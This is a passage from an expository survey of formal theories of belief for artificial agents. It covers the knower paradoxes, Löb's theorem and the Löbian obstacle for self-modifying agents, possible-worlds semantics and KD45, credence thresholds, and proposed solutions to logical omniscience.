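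However, a much weaker form of Self-trust causes the same problem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, considers KD45, the most common modal logic of belief. It includes Closure, Introspection and Consistency, and a rule that the agent believes whatever the logic proves. By this rule, the agent believes that it believes no contradiction. This is equivalent to believing "if I believe this contradiction, then it is true", which is Self-trust for contradictions only. Ahrenbach shows that this one case makes KD45 inconsistent if its language contains suitable self-referential sentences.

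KD45 treats belief as an operator, so using an operator does not by itself prevent the paradox. Montague had suggested that operators would prevent it, at least for necessity, and many philosophers agreed. Grim (1993) calls this view "at least seriously incomplete", and Perlis argues that modal logics are no safer than predicates once they allow the same self-reference. Operators usually seem safe because the languages that contain them cannot form D.

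### Restricting the principles

In 1986, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque replied to Montague and Thomason by keeping belief as a predicate but applying the principles only to what Bolander calls regular sentences. In a regular sentence, "believes" applies only to the quotation of another regular sentence, never to a variable or to a description like "what you get when you fill the blank". D is not regular, so Self-trust does not cover it, and the second step of the proof fails. Des Rivières and Levesque proved that with this restriction both sets of principles are consistent with arithmetic.

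Under the restriction, the principles still apply to sentences such as "there is a number that the agent believes to be Mike's telephone number", because the variable is inside the quotation. But the principles no longer cover most of the general statements that made the predicate attractive. In Bolander's example, a user believes that a computer system utters only what it believes, and also believes that the system has uttered "the door is locked". The user can still hold both beliefs, but Closure does not apply to the general one, so the theory does not guarantee that the user will conclude that the system believes the door is locked.

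Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus recovered the user's belief in 1998 by allowing statements about all sentences in a designated set. Bolander extends the principles to sentences such as "the agent believes something about love" and shows that they cannot be extended much further. Suppose that a note on the robot's charger contains only the sentence "There is a sentence on this note that the robot does not believe." If the robot believes this sentence exactly when it is true, a contradiction follows without any arithmetic or substitution. Yet the same sentence would be harmless if it were somewhere else and the note contained only "the door is locked". A rule based only on the form of sentences therefore has to exclude harmless ones along with the paradoxical ones.

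Other logicians weaken the principles instead of restricting the sentences they cover. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, replaces "if the agent knows p, then p" with "if the agent knows p, then 'p' is true". His theory allows the step from "'p' is true" to p only if it has already proved that 'p' is true, so one cannot take the step within a supposition. This blocks a short proof of Montague's theorem that supposes the agent knows D and infers D. Gorbow proves that his theory is consistent even though its principles cover every sentence. In his theory, however, calling a sentence true is no longer always equivalent to asserting it. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) keeps more of the usual logic of knowledge by weakening the rule that the agent knows whatever the theory proves.

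### Belief as provability

Perlis mentions provability as one plausible model of belief. This model idealises the derivability account. Its base set contains the axioms of a theory that includes arithmetic, its deduction rules are those of full logic, and the number of steps is unlimited. A believer defined this way satisfies Closure, Theorems and Introspection, but a result Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why it cannot satisfy Self-trust.

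Leon Henkin had asked about sentences that assert their own provability, in contrast to Gödel's, which assert that they are unprovable. Löb's answer was a general theorem. If a theory of this kind proves "if p is provable, then p", it also proves p. With □p for "the theory proves p", the theorem is

□(□p → p) → □p.

Suppose the robot can prove the sentence F, "if I can prove that the alarm is on, then the alarm is on". Let E be the sentence "if I can prove E, then the alarm is on", which the robot can construct in the same way as D. The robot first supposes that it can prove E. Then it can also prove that it can prove E, and from E and this fact it can prove that the alarm is on. By F, the alarm is on. The robot has now shown that if it can prove E, the alarm is on. This is E itself, so the robot has proved E. It can see that it has proved E, and concludes that the alarm is on without having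 checked it.

The robot can therefore accept "if I can prove p, then p" only for sentences p that it can prove anyway. If it accepted this for all sentences, it would prove every sentence, including false ones. Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is the special case in which p is a contradiction.

This becomes a practical problem for a machine that builds its own successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announces work from 2013 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wanted to describe agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents with the same goals. Suppose the robot acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same theory. The robot cannot foresee all of its successor's actions, so it has to argue in general terms that they will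 be safe because the successor will act only on proofs of safety. This argument requires the principle "if the theory proves that an action is safe, then it is safe", which the robot cannot in general prove. It could use a stronger theory to prove that a successor with a weaker one is safe, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle, and it is still a reason to ask for less than certainty. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a system cannot fully certify its successor, and it requires only approximate trust over a limited period. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as logical induction does for mathematical sentences. They sketch conditions under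 which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

Limiting the length of proofs does not help much. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs in 2019, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that cooperates with another only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. By the bounded theorem, if the limit is large enough, two copies of this program find the proof and cooperate, even though neither seems able to begin because each needs a proof of what the other will do. A very small value of Konolige's limit k would prevent such reasoning, but the robot could then do little reasoning of any kind.

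### Worlds for provability

Provability also has a modal logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb. It adds Löb's theorem to the basic principles that modal logics share. In 1976, Robert Solovay proved that GL captures all the general principles of provability that Peano arithmetic can prove. A modal formula is a theorem of GL if and only if Peano arithmetic proves every sentence produced by reading □ as "provable in Peano arithmetic" and replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic.

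GL also has a possible-worlds semantics. Each model consists of finitely many worlds with arrows between some of them, and □p is true at a world if p is true at every world its arrows reach. No world may have an arrow to itself, and if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, an arrow must also lead from u to w. The theorems of GL are exactly the formulas that are true at every world in every such model.

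A model with two worlds and one arrow, from u to v, illustrates this. No arrows leave v, so every sentence counts as provable there, even a contradiction. At u, a contradiction is not provable, because an arrow leads to v and contradictions are false there. But "no contradiction is provable" is not provable at u either, because it is false at v. So at u the theory is consistent but cannot prove that it is, as Gödel's result requires.

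These results show that a definition of belief by derivation can have an exact possible-worlds semantics. But the worlds are not ways the agent takes reality to be. At every world in these models, at least one sentence that counts as provable is false. At u, for example, "a contradiction is provable" is false but counts as provable because it is true at v. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, as mathematicians generally think, then none of these worlds is the actual one. On the possible-worlds account, by contrast, if all of an agent's beliefs are true, the actual world must be one of the worlds those beliefs leave open.

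Solovay's theorem also covers only general principles. If one robot adds true sentences about doors to Peano arithmetic and another adds true sentences about the moon, provability in both theories satisfies GL, although the robots believe different things. To find out what either robot believes about doors, we still have to look at its axioms and what follows from them.

### How much the paradoxes count against derivability

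The derivability account itself is consistent. It defines a robot's beliefs from the outside, as the sentences that its rules can derive from its base set, and D either is or is not one of them. If the robot can derive D, D is false and the robot has a false belief about itself. If it cannot, D is a truth that the robot does not believe. Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine can answer "no" when asked about D, and its owner can see that D is true without any contradiction. Thomason's theorem shows only that no such set of beliefs satisfies all five of his principles. The house robot with its three sentences cannot form D.

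The paradoxes limit how a robot can reason about its own beliefs, though some of the difficulty comes from ignoring time. Perlis describes an agent that has exactly two beliefs and then comes to believe that it has exactly two. The new belief is false as soon as the agent has it, because it is the third. If the agent believed that it had exactly two beliefs a moment ago, it would be right. Perlis suggests that theories of belief should allow for such changes in an agent's beliefs, even when they describe its conclusions as a single fixed set.

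The possible-worlds account has some advantage here. If a proposition is a set of worlds, D expresses a proposition only if a suitable set exists, and there may be none. Suppose there is just one world, and the robot leaves it open. D would have to express either the set containing that world or the empty set. If it expresses the set containing the world, the robot believes D, so D should be false there. If it expresses the empty set, the robot does not believe D, so D should be true there. Neither set works, so in this case D expresses no proposition and the robot has nothing paradoxical to believe.

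But anyone who says that D expresses no proposition has to explain what people understand when they read it, since it seems to make a clear claim about the robot. A robot that keeps its notes in English could also store D and use it in reasoning, and an engineer could not predict what the robot will do with D from the fact that it expresses no proposition.

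## Belief as truth in every world the system leaves open

A robot that learns that the door is locked can use this as a premise to derive something else. It has also ruled out every way things might be in which the door is unlocked. On the possible-worlds account, a system believes whatever is true in all the worlds it has not ruled out.

### Hintikka's definition

Hintikka proposed this definition in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). His basic assumption, which Rendsvig and colleagues quote from a later work, was that ascribing an attitude to someone divides the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that do not. In an example from Jago (2006), if I don't know whether it is raining, situations with and without rain are both possible for me. When I see rain outside my window, I rule out the dry situation.

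The definition needs less than the phrase "possible world" suggests. For the house robot, eight rows of a table are enough. Hintikka divided only those worlds that the language in use can tell apart, and in 1962 he worked with partial descriptions of worlds, which he called model sets. He later preferred the word "scenarios" to the philosophers' term, which he called "a symptom of intellectual megalomania" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*).

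Logicians now usually state the definition with a Kripke model, named after Saul Kripke. It has three parts:

- a set W of worlds;
- a relation R between worlds, which one can draw as arrows, where an arrow from w to v means that the system, as it is in w, leaves v open;
- a valuation V, which settles at which worlds each basic sentence is true.

With Bp for "the system believes p", the truth condition is

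Bp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that wRv.

The model uses a relation rather than a single set of open worlds because a system's beliefs can differ from world to world. Two worlds can agree about the door, the key and the alarm and differ only in what the robot leaves open, so that Bp is true at one and false at the other. The model can therefore represent an owner who is unsure whether the robot believes p, and a robot that has beliefs about its own beliefs.

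### The robot without derivations

For the robot's beliefs about the house, one set of open worlds is enough. A sentence rules out the worlds at which it is false:

| Sentence the robot accepts | Worlds it rules out | Worlds still open |
|---|---|---|
| If L then K | w3, w4 | w1, w2, w5, w6, w7, w8 |
| If K then A | w2, w6 | w1, w5, w7, w8 |
| L | w5, w7, w8 | w1 |

The two conditionals leave four worlds open. The alarm is on in w1, w5 and w7 and off in w8, so the robot has no belief either way about the alarm. It does believe that if the door is locked, the alarm is on, because this is true in all four worlds. When it also accepts L, only w1 is left, where all three basic propositions are true. The robot now believes K and A, and the number of steps separating them from L makes no difference, even in a chain of a thousand conditionals.

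Konolige's robot, with modus ponens as its only rule, could not infer from "the key is not in the drawer" that the door is not locked. On the possible-worlds account, the robot does believe the door is not locked, because not-K (the key is not in the drawer) and the two conditionals leave only w7 and w8 open, and the door is unlocked in both. If a system's deduction rules include all the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not", and it has no limit on steps, it can derive exactly the sentences that are true in every world where its base set is true. For sentences like the robot's, the two definitions therefore disagree only about systems whose reasoning is incomplete, because the possible-worlds account credits even those systems with believing every logical consequence of their base sets.

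The two accounts also differ on contradictions. If the robot accepted not-A in addition to its three sentences, then on Konolige's account with a step limit of 1, it would still believe L, K and not-A. On the possible-worlds account, it would believe every sentence, because no world would be left open and any sentence is trivially true throughout an empty set of worlds.

### Consistency and beliefs about belief

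Logicians usually exclude this last case by a condition on R. Two more conditions concern what a system believes about its own beliefs.

| Condition on the arrows | Principle | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world. | D: Bp → not B(not p) | The system's beliefs are consistent. |
| Transitive: if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one leads from u to w. | 4: Bp → BBp | If it believes p, it believes that it does. |
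| Euclidean: if arrows lead from u to v and from u to w, one leads from v to w. | 5: not Bp → B(not Bp) | If it does not believe p, it believes that it does not. |

p and not-p are never both true in the same world, so a system that leaves at least one world open cannot believe both. If the arrows are transitive, any world that can be reached from an open world is already open. So if p is true in all the open worlds, Bp is true in all of them too, and the system believes that it believes p. If the arrows are Euclidean, every open world has an arrow to every open world, including itself. So if p is false in one open world, Bp is false in all of them, and the system believes that it does not believe p.

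The logic called K contains what holds in every Kripke model, including closure under modus ponens. Adding D, 4 and 5 gives KD45. Herzig and Lorini (2009) point out in *Individual and collective intentionality* that, when 4 and 5 are combined, the AI system leaves the same worlds open from each of its open worlds as from the actual one. A single non-empty set of worlds therefore fully records what the system believes, including what it believes about itself.

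KD45 allows false beliefs. Ruling them out would require an arrow from every world to itself, so that the actual world was always among those left open. If the owner unlocks the door while the robot is charging, the actual world becomes w5, but the robot still leaves only w1 open. The arrows then run from w5 to w1 and from w1 to itself. They satisfy all three conditions, and the robot falsely believes that the door is locked.

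If the robot then sees that the door is unlocked, just removing the worlds that this rules out would leave it with none. Herzig and Lorini list three remedies: letting beliefs become inconsistent, having the system reject information that contradicts its beliefs, or adding a separate mechanism for revising beliefs. According to Caie, in *Doxastic Logic*, theories that developed from 1985 work by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson take the third approach, and describe an agent by both its beliefs and its policy for revising them.

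Principle 5 is the most disputed. Hintikka rejected its counterpart for knowledge, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his own logic of belief was closest to KD4, which omits 5. The counterpart causes trouble when combined with two other plausible principles, that a system believes whatever it knows, and that when it believes p it believes that it knows p. Suppose the robot believes p, and so believes that it knows p. If it did not know p, then by the counterpart of 5 it would know that it didn't, and would therefore believe that it didn't, which would make its beliefs inconsistent. So it must know p, which means p must be true, and no belief could ever be false. Herzig and Lorini reasonably blame the counterpart of 5, since a robot that is wrong about the door has no way of noticing that it lacks knowledge.

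Some consequences of 4 and 5 also follow from a weaker principle. G. E. Moore observed that it is absurd to say "The sun is shining, but I don't believe that it is", though this could well be true. In KD45 nobody can believe a sentence of this form. Rieger, in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, compares several logics and finds that the weakest one with this result needs only the principle that if a system believes it does not believe p, then it does not believe p. One can defend this principle as a way to avoid false beliefs, without assuming that the system can inspect its own state.

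Caie doubts there is a real question about whether KD45 is the correct logic of ideal belief. He finds it more natural to see each set of conditions as defining a type of idealised believer that is useful for some purposes and not others. An engineer could therefore adopt axioms 4 and 5 for a robot that keeps a record of its own beliefs and drop them for one that doesn't.

### Credence as weight spread over worlds

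So far a world is either open or not. To represent degrees of belief, one gives each world a weight of 0 or more, so that the weights add up to 1. A system's credence in a proposition is the total weight of the worlds where the proposition is true. Suppose the robot accepts the two conditionals but has only weak evidence about the door:

| World | What is true there | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | locked, key in drawer, alarm on | 0.6 |
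| w5 | unlocked, key in drawer, alarm on | 0.1 |
| w7 | unlocked, key elsewhere, alarm on | 0.1 |
| w8 | unlocked, key elsewhere, alarm off | 0.2 |

The robot's credence that the door is locked is 0.6, and its credence that the alarm is on is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. On the usual betting interpretation, it should pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the alarm is on. If it learns for certain that the door is locked, it removes w5, w7 and w8 and rescales the remaining weights, so w1 has weight 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.

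Believing p can be defined as having credence 1 in p. If there are finitely many worlds, this is equivalent to Hintikka's definition, where the open worlds are those with nonzero credence. But people believe many things without being certain of them. An alternative is to count a proposition as believed when its credence is at least some threshold, such as 0.99.

In 1961, the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a problem with defining belief as credence that reaches a threshold. A fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner has 1,000 possible worlds, one for each winner, each with a weight of 0.001. "Ticket 1 will lose" is true in 999 of them, so it has a credence of 0.999, and a system with a threshold of 0.99 believes it. The system believes the same of every other ticket. It also believes that tickets 1 to 10 will all lose, which has a credence of 0.99, but not that tickets 1 to 11 will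 all lose, which has a credence of 0.989. Its credence that all the tickets will lose is 0. Belief by threshold is therefore not closed under conjunction, whereas belief as truth in every open world is, because if p and q are each true in all those worlds, so is "p and q".

Modus ponens can fail too, even without a lottery. With the weights in the table and a threshold of 0.75, the robot believes that the alarm is on (0.8). It also believes that if the alarm is on, the door is locked, because this conditional is true in w1 and w8 and so has a credence of 0.8. But it does not believe that the door is locked (0.6).

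For some weights and thresholds, the two kinds of belief agree. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* lays down postulates for all-or-nothing belief, including closure under conjunction. Together they imply that there is one strongest believed proposition and that the system believes exactly what follows from it. The paper then examines when such beliefs are compatible with a threshold above one half. The robot's beliefs are compatible with a threshold of 0.6, because every set of worlds that contains w1 reaches it and no other set does, since the remaining worlds add up to only 0.4. The robot then believes whatever is true in w1. In the lottery, where all the worlds weigh the same, the only threshold that works is so high that the system believes only what is certain.

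Herzig and Lorini describe degrees of belief that avoid the lottery paradox by using nested sets of worlds instead of probabilities. Each degree has its own set, and higher degrees have larger sets. The system believes p to degree 0.9 if p is true in every world in the set for 0.9. Each degree obeys KD45, so a system that believes two sentences to the same degree also believes their conjunction to that degree. If the system treats all lottery tickets alike, any set that rules out a win for one ticket must rule out a win for every ticket, so the system does not believe to any degree that ticket 1 will lose.

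This definition may be closer to how people talk about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some find it natural to say that a rational ticket holder, even with a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose, does not believe it but treats it as an open question. The same person may believe that her son is at school, even though she is much less confident of that. If so, the worlds she leaves open are not simply the most probable ones, and no probability threshold will pick them out.

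### Two names for one planet

"Hesperus" was a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. Both are the planet Venus. Someone who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is visible tonight without believing that Phosphorus is. But if each name simply stands for the planet, "Hesperus is visible tonight" and "Phosphorus is visible tonight" are true in the same possible worlds, so under this definition a system that believes one also believes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong but does not seem to believe that Clark Kent is strong, although he is the same man.

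One reply is that Venus need not fit both descriptions in every world a person leaves open. In some of these worlds, one bright body appears in the evening and a different one before dawn. A person who has not ruled out such worlds can believe that the evening body will appear tonight without believing the same of the morning one. The reply also works for robots that do not use names. For example, a robot that tracks the same cat on its front and back cameras may leave open a world with two cats. The reply does not explain why the belief is about Venus, or about this cat, since other objects could fit the same description.

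Stalnaker has another reply, described in *possible world semantics*. When we say that someone believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus, we may be reporting their belief that the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true. That sentence is false in some possible worlds, because its words could have had other meanings, so learning that it is true rules those worlds out. He says the same about mathematics. But the robot with two cameras has no relevant sentence to be wrong about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers have followed him. The derivability account explains such cases more easily, as it did with Becky, who had no stored sentence connecting Mark Twain with Sam Clemens.

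### Not knowing who, where or when one is

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, discusses a case from the philosopher John Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can rule out more worlds with each book, but he cannot learn from either that he is Lingens or that he is on the sixth floor.

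Lewis adds an extreme case in which two gods live in the same world and know exactly which world it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. They have only one world left open, so on Hintikka's definition they believe every truth, yet neither knows which of the two gods he is.

Lewis concludes that the objects of belief are properties, and that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. This account still covers all beliefs about what the world is like, since believing that glue dissolves in acetone amounts to ascribing to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. It also covers beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as the belief that one is on the sixth floor, which ascribes a property that only some inhabitants of a world have. Philosophers often state the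 proposal using centred worlds, which are worlds with one individual and one time marked. The truth condition stays the same except that centred worlds replace worlds.

The robot's possibilities must specify a time as well as a world, because "The alarm is on" may be true at eleven at night and false at noon in the same world. Each of the eight rows in its table therefore describes a way the house might be now, rather than a complete world. If a power cut reset its clock, the robot could know the entire history of the house, past and future, and still not know whether the alarm is on.

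Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever objected in 2013 that Lewis's new objects of belief do not solve the problem, and that his explanation depends entirely on the unexplained notion of ascribing a property to oneself. For example, adding a dot for a robot's position to its map only puts one more item on the map. The dot becomes a belief about where *it* is when the steering program plans the robot's next movement from the dot. A set of centred worlds records which position the robot takes to be its own, but leaves out the connection to movement that makes the robot take that position as its own.

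### Belief without an inner language

Many robots navigate by a map and store no sentences about where things are. The derivability account does not apply to such a robot until someone identifies a base set. On the possible-worlds account, the robot believes whatever is true in every world where the map is accurate. If the map puts the charger two metres from the door, the robot believes that the distance is less than three metres, less than four, and so on, without having to store or derive each of these separately. On this account, a robot with a map and another with a database can have the same beliefs.

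Maps also change the way sets of worlds do. If someone moves a mountain north on a map, its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis change too, whereas a system of sentences has to infer each consequence. Sets of worlds are more flexible than maps in other respects. A map can hardly show that there are lakes east of the mountain without showing how many, but a set can include worlds with two lakes and worlds with ten. Neither represents inconsistent beliefs well, unless one gives the believer several maps or sets of worlds and explains how they interact.

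The account also suits believers whose concepts differ from ours. Stalnaker borrows from Dennett the case of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands what doctors are. She can rule out some of the possibilities in which her father is not a doctor, and more as she grows older, so we don't have to say exactly when she acquired the belief. Similarly, when a dog runs to the door at the sound of a car, we can describe which possibilities it has ruled out without deciding whether it believes that its *owner* has arrived. For a dog, though, we would probably want to drop principles 4 and 5, because they imply that it also has beliefs about everything it does and does not believe.

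The definition has so few requirements that it is easy to satisfy. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, steer them down towards the low-oxygen water where they thrive. One could say that a bacterium leaves open only worlds in which such water lies in the direction its magnets point. The philosopher Fred Dretske accepted that the magnets represent this direction but denied that the bacterium believes anything. He thought that belief requires many such systems, some of them learned, working together to guide behaviour, and that exactly how many is a question of terminology.

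## Why worlds make believers logically perfect, and the proposed repairs

On the possible-worlds account, the house robot believes A ("the alarm is on") as soon as it accepts its three sentences. The account also implies that every system believes all the consequences of its beliefs, however hard they are to find, a property logicians call logical omniscience.

### The proof

A system believes p if and only if p is true in every world it leaves open. Two results follow from this definition:

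- *Every logical truth.* A logical truth is true in every possible world, so it is true in every world the system leaves open, and the system believes it.
- *Every consequence.* Suppose the system believes p₁, …, pₙ, and q follows from them. In any world it leaves open, p₁, …, pₙ are all true, so q is true there as well. The system therefore believes q.

Neither step involves memory or time. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* notes that agents in such models know every tautology, no matter how long it is or how little they can remember. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) calls it an "absurd consequence" that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic knows all its theorems.

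Real people miss much easier consequences. In a puzzle that Parikh takes from a lecture by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball must cost 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students gave the wrong answer, as did 164 of 293 students at Michigan. On the possible-worlds account, a student who accepts both facts about the prices already believes that the ball costs 5 cents.

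In some applications omniscience makes the account useless. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention computer security, where one wants to reason about attackers who cannot factor a large number. The factors of a number are the same in every possible world, so an omniscient attacker would know them, and no encryption that relies on keeping them secret would be safe.

### An ideal believer or a special sense of "believe"

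Stalnaker described two ways to reconcile the possible-worlds account with these facts. The account might describe ideal believers, whom real believers only resemble. Or it might describe real believers but use "believe" in a special sense, for what is implicit in their beliefs.

He considered several motives for idealising. A theorist may want a simpler theory for cases where limits on reasoning matter little, as a physicist ignores friction. The theory may describe an equilibrium, the state believers would reach if they finished thinking. It may set a standard for believers to aim at. Or theorists may idealise because they don't know how to describe belief otherwise, which explains why the assumption is common but doesn't justify it.

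None of these motives fits the house robot well. Whether it can answer a question about the alarm depends on whether its step limit is 1 or 2, so its limits are not negligible. A robot with a fixed limit never reaches the equilibrium. Harman's point about clutter also gives us reason to doubt that anything with a finite memory should believe every consequence of its beliefs.

Stalnaker also pointed out that computation would be useless to a logically omniscient agent. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine which moves are best, but a chess program searches because it doesn't yet have the answer. If it already believed every consequence of the rules and the position, the search would add nothing to its beliefs. This is a difficulty for a definition of belief meant to apply to machines that compute.

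The special sense of "believe" avoids this problem because a robot can implicitly believe A and still need to compute before it can say so. But the owner heard the robot deny that the alarm was on and wanted to know whether it had lied. An implicit belief that the robot could not use doesn't help answer that.

### Where the two accounts coincide

Konolige proved that his logic reduces to the standard modal logic of belief under two conditions. Every believer's deduction rules must be complete, so that they can derive whatever follows logically, and the stores that represent other believers must be able to nest without limit.

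For sentences about the house, completeness is enough, because a believer with complete rules can derive whatever is true in every world where its base set is true. Conversely, if the base set consists of all the sentences that are true in every one of a given set of open worlds, sound rules add nothing to it.

The condition on nesting extends this to beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the robot has a store for its owner, but the owner's store contains no store for what the owner thinks the robot believes. The robot then cannot draw conclusions about that third level, whereas standard modal logic implies that it believes them all. So a believer defined by derivation is also omniscient if its rules are complete and it has no limit on steps.

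Wooldridge, in *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, generalises both accounts by considering all the belief states a system could get into. If every such state that contains the beliefs in a set S also contains p, an observer who knows that the system believes S can conclude that it believes p. This is like truth in every possible world, but it uses possible states of the believer instead of worlds, and those states need not contain every logical consequence of the beliefs in them. The observer must first know which states the system can be in and what it believes in each.

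### Partial and inconsistent situations

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), Hector Levesque replaced worlds with situations. A situation can make a sentence true, false, both or neither. It makes "P or Q" true if it makes either part true, makes "not P" true if it makes P false, and treats "if P then Q" as "not P or Q". A system explicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation the system leaves open. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all the ordinary possible worlds compatible with those situations.

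The robot then implicitly believes A, but it need not explicitly believe either K ("the key is in the drawer") or A. A situation can make L ("the door is locked") both true and false, K only false, and A neither true nor false. In that situation, "If L then K" is true because L is false as well as true, and "If K then A" is true because K is false. All three stored sentences are therefore true, but K and A are not.

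Explicit belief is still closed under some logic. Anyone who explicitly believes "P and Q" also explicitly believes P, and anyone who explicitly believes P also explicitly believes "P or Q". If the sentences are lists of alternatives joined by "or", checking what follows from them is as quick as in Kaplan and Schubert's clause-storing machine, which did not believe K either.

The main objection is that Levesque's logic gives the wrong reason for the robot's failure to infer K. In this logic, the robot fails only because it leaves open a situation in which the door is both locked and not locked. It still explicitly believes "the key is in the drawer, or the door is both locked and not locked". But a robot that stops reasoning because its battery is low need not consider such a situation possible. And if the sentences are long enough and mix "and" with "or", even the inferences that the logic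 still requires can take more computation than the robot has time for.

### Awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed that one has to be aware of a concept to have beliefs about it. In their model, each agent has a list of the sentences it is aware of at each world. With 𝒜(w) for that list,

p is an explicit belief at w if and only if p is true in every open world and p is in 𝒜(w).

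The robot therefore explicitly believes A if A is on its list, but the formal definition leaves open which sentences go on the list. One option is to count an agent as aware of any sentence whose concepts it has. The robot's third sentence mentions the alarm, so the robot has that concept and believes A however long the derivation is. Another option is to count an agent as aware of only the sentences whose truth it can work out in the time available. The robot then believes A only if it can derive A in that time, but this makes derivation determine what the robot believes, when truth across worlds was supposed to determine it.

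Parikh's objection uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians are aware of the conjecture but don't know whether it is true, so a lack of awareness, in the ordinary sense, cannot explain why they don't know. Wooldridge reports that Konolige criticised both this logic and Levesque's as ad hoc.

Later work makes awareness less arbitrary. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, compute it from an agent's base set, so a theorist need not supply a separate list. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper represent it with sets of worlds, some more detailed than others. For example, a robot with no concept of an alarm would have a table of four worlds covering only the door and the key. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, explain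 that parts of such a model can represent an agent's own view, whereas Fagin and Halpern's lists make most sense from an outside modeller's viewpoint. Models of this kind give a good account of missing concepts, but the house robot has all the concepts it needs.

Awareness also does not allow contradictory beliefs. If an agent leaves at least one world open, all its explicit beliefs are true there, so they are consistent. If the robot accepted not-A along with its three sentences, no world would be left open, and its explicit beliefs would depend only on the list.

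### Impossible worlds

Hintikka suggested in 1975 that people fail to rule out some worlds that are logically impossible. Someone who believes that 91 is prime would not rule out worlds where it is, although 91 is 7 × 13. Halpern and Pucella define such a world by a list of the sentences that are true at it. The list need not obey any logic, and belief is still defined as truth in every world the person has not ruled out.

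Under this definition, the robot may or may not believe A, depending on which worlds it leaves open. Suppose it leaves open w1 and an impossible world whose list contains L, K and both conditionals but not A. It then believes L, K and both conditionals but not A, which matches Konolige's robot under a limit of 1. If the list also contains not-A and the robot leaves open only the impossible world, it holds the contradictory beliefs that were a problem for awareness.

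But this approach is too permissive, because it can give a system any set of beliefs. The system will believe exactly the sentences we choose if it leaves open only one world, an impossible one where exactly those sentences are true. That world then only lists the system's beliefs, as a belief box would, so we can't use it to predict what else the system believes.

One could allow only impossible worlds without obvious mistakes. Suppose every world left open must obey modus ponens, so that if P and "if P then Q" are true there, Q is too. This excludes the robot's impossible world, where K and "If K then A" are true but A is not. If a derivation's premises are true in a world and its conclusion is not, at least one step must fail there. So if we rule out every world that breaks an easy step, a believer must believe whatever follows from its beliefs by easy steps, however many steps it takes.

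Hintikka wanted to admit only worlds whose contradictions are too subtle for the believer to notice. He measured subtlety roughly by how many individuals one has to consider together, as in "everyone has a neighbour who trusts someone". This helps with some hard mathematics, but the robot's sentences use only "if" and "not", so under his proposal the robot still believes A, even if reaching A takes a chain of a thousand conditionals.

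### Algorithmic knowledge

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994 that an agent explicitly knows a sentence exactly when its algorithm, given that sentence, returns "Yes" rather than "No" or "?". The algorithm can make mistakes, so Pucella grants in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* that one could equally call the result belief.

This is close to Kaplan and Schubert's belief machine, but it also keeps the worlds to represent implicit knowledge. Pucella connects implicit and explicit knowledge through the agent's observations. An agent cannot tell two states of the world apart if it has made the same observations in both, and this determines what it implicitly knows. It derives what it explicitly knows from the same observations, using its own deduction rules.

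Pucella's main example is an attacker who intercepts encrypted messages. If the attacker has a message and the key that unlocks it, one of the rules lets the attacker read the message, but no rule breaks a code. Suppose the attacker intercepts three things:

- a secret locked with one code;
- the key to that code, itself locked with a second code;
- the key to the second code, unlocked.

The attacker can use the third item to unlock the second, and then use the key inside to unlock the secret. Without the third item, the attacker can derive nothing about the secret. A designer who wants to show that a system is secure needs both notions of knowledge to say that one user implicitly knows that the attacker cannot explicitly know the secret.

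The robot believes A if its algorithm finds A before it stops. This seems right as a description of a machine, but it makes belief depend on derivability again. Pucella acknowledges that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting logical properties in general, since an algorithm could return any answers. To get laws of belief, one has to specify the agent's algorithm.

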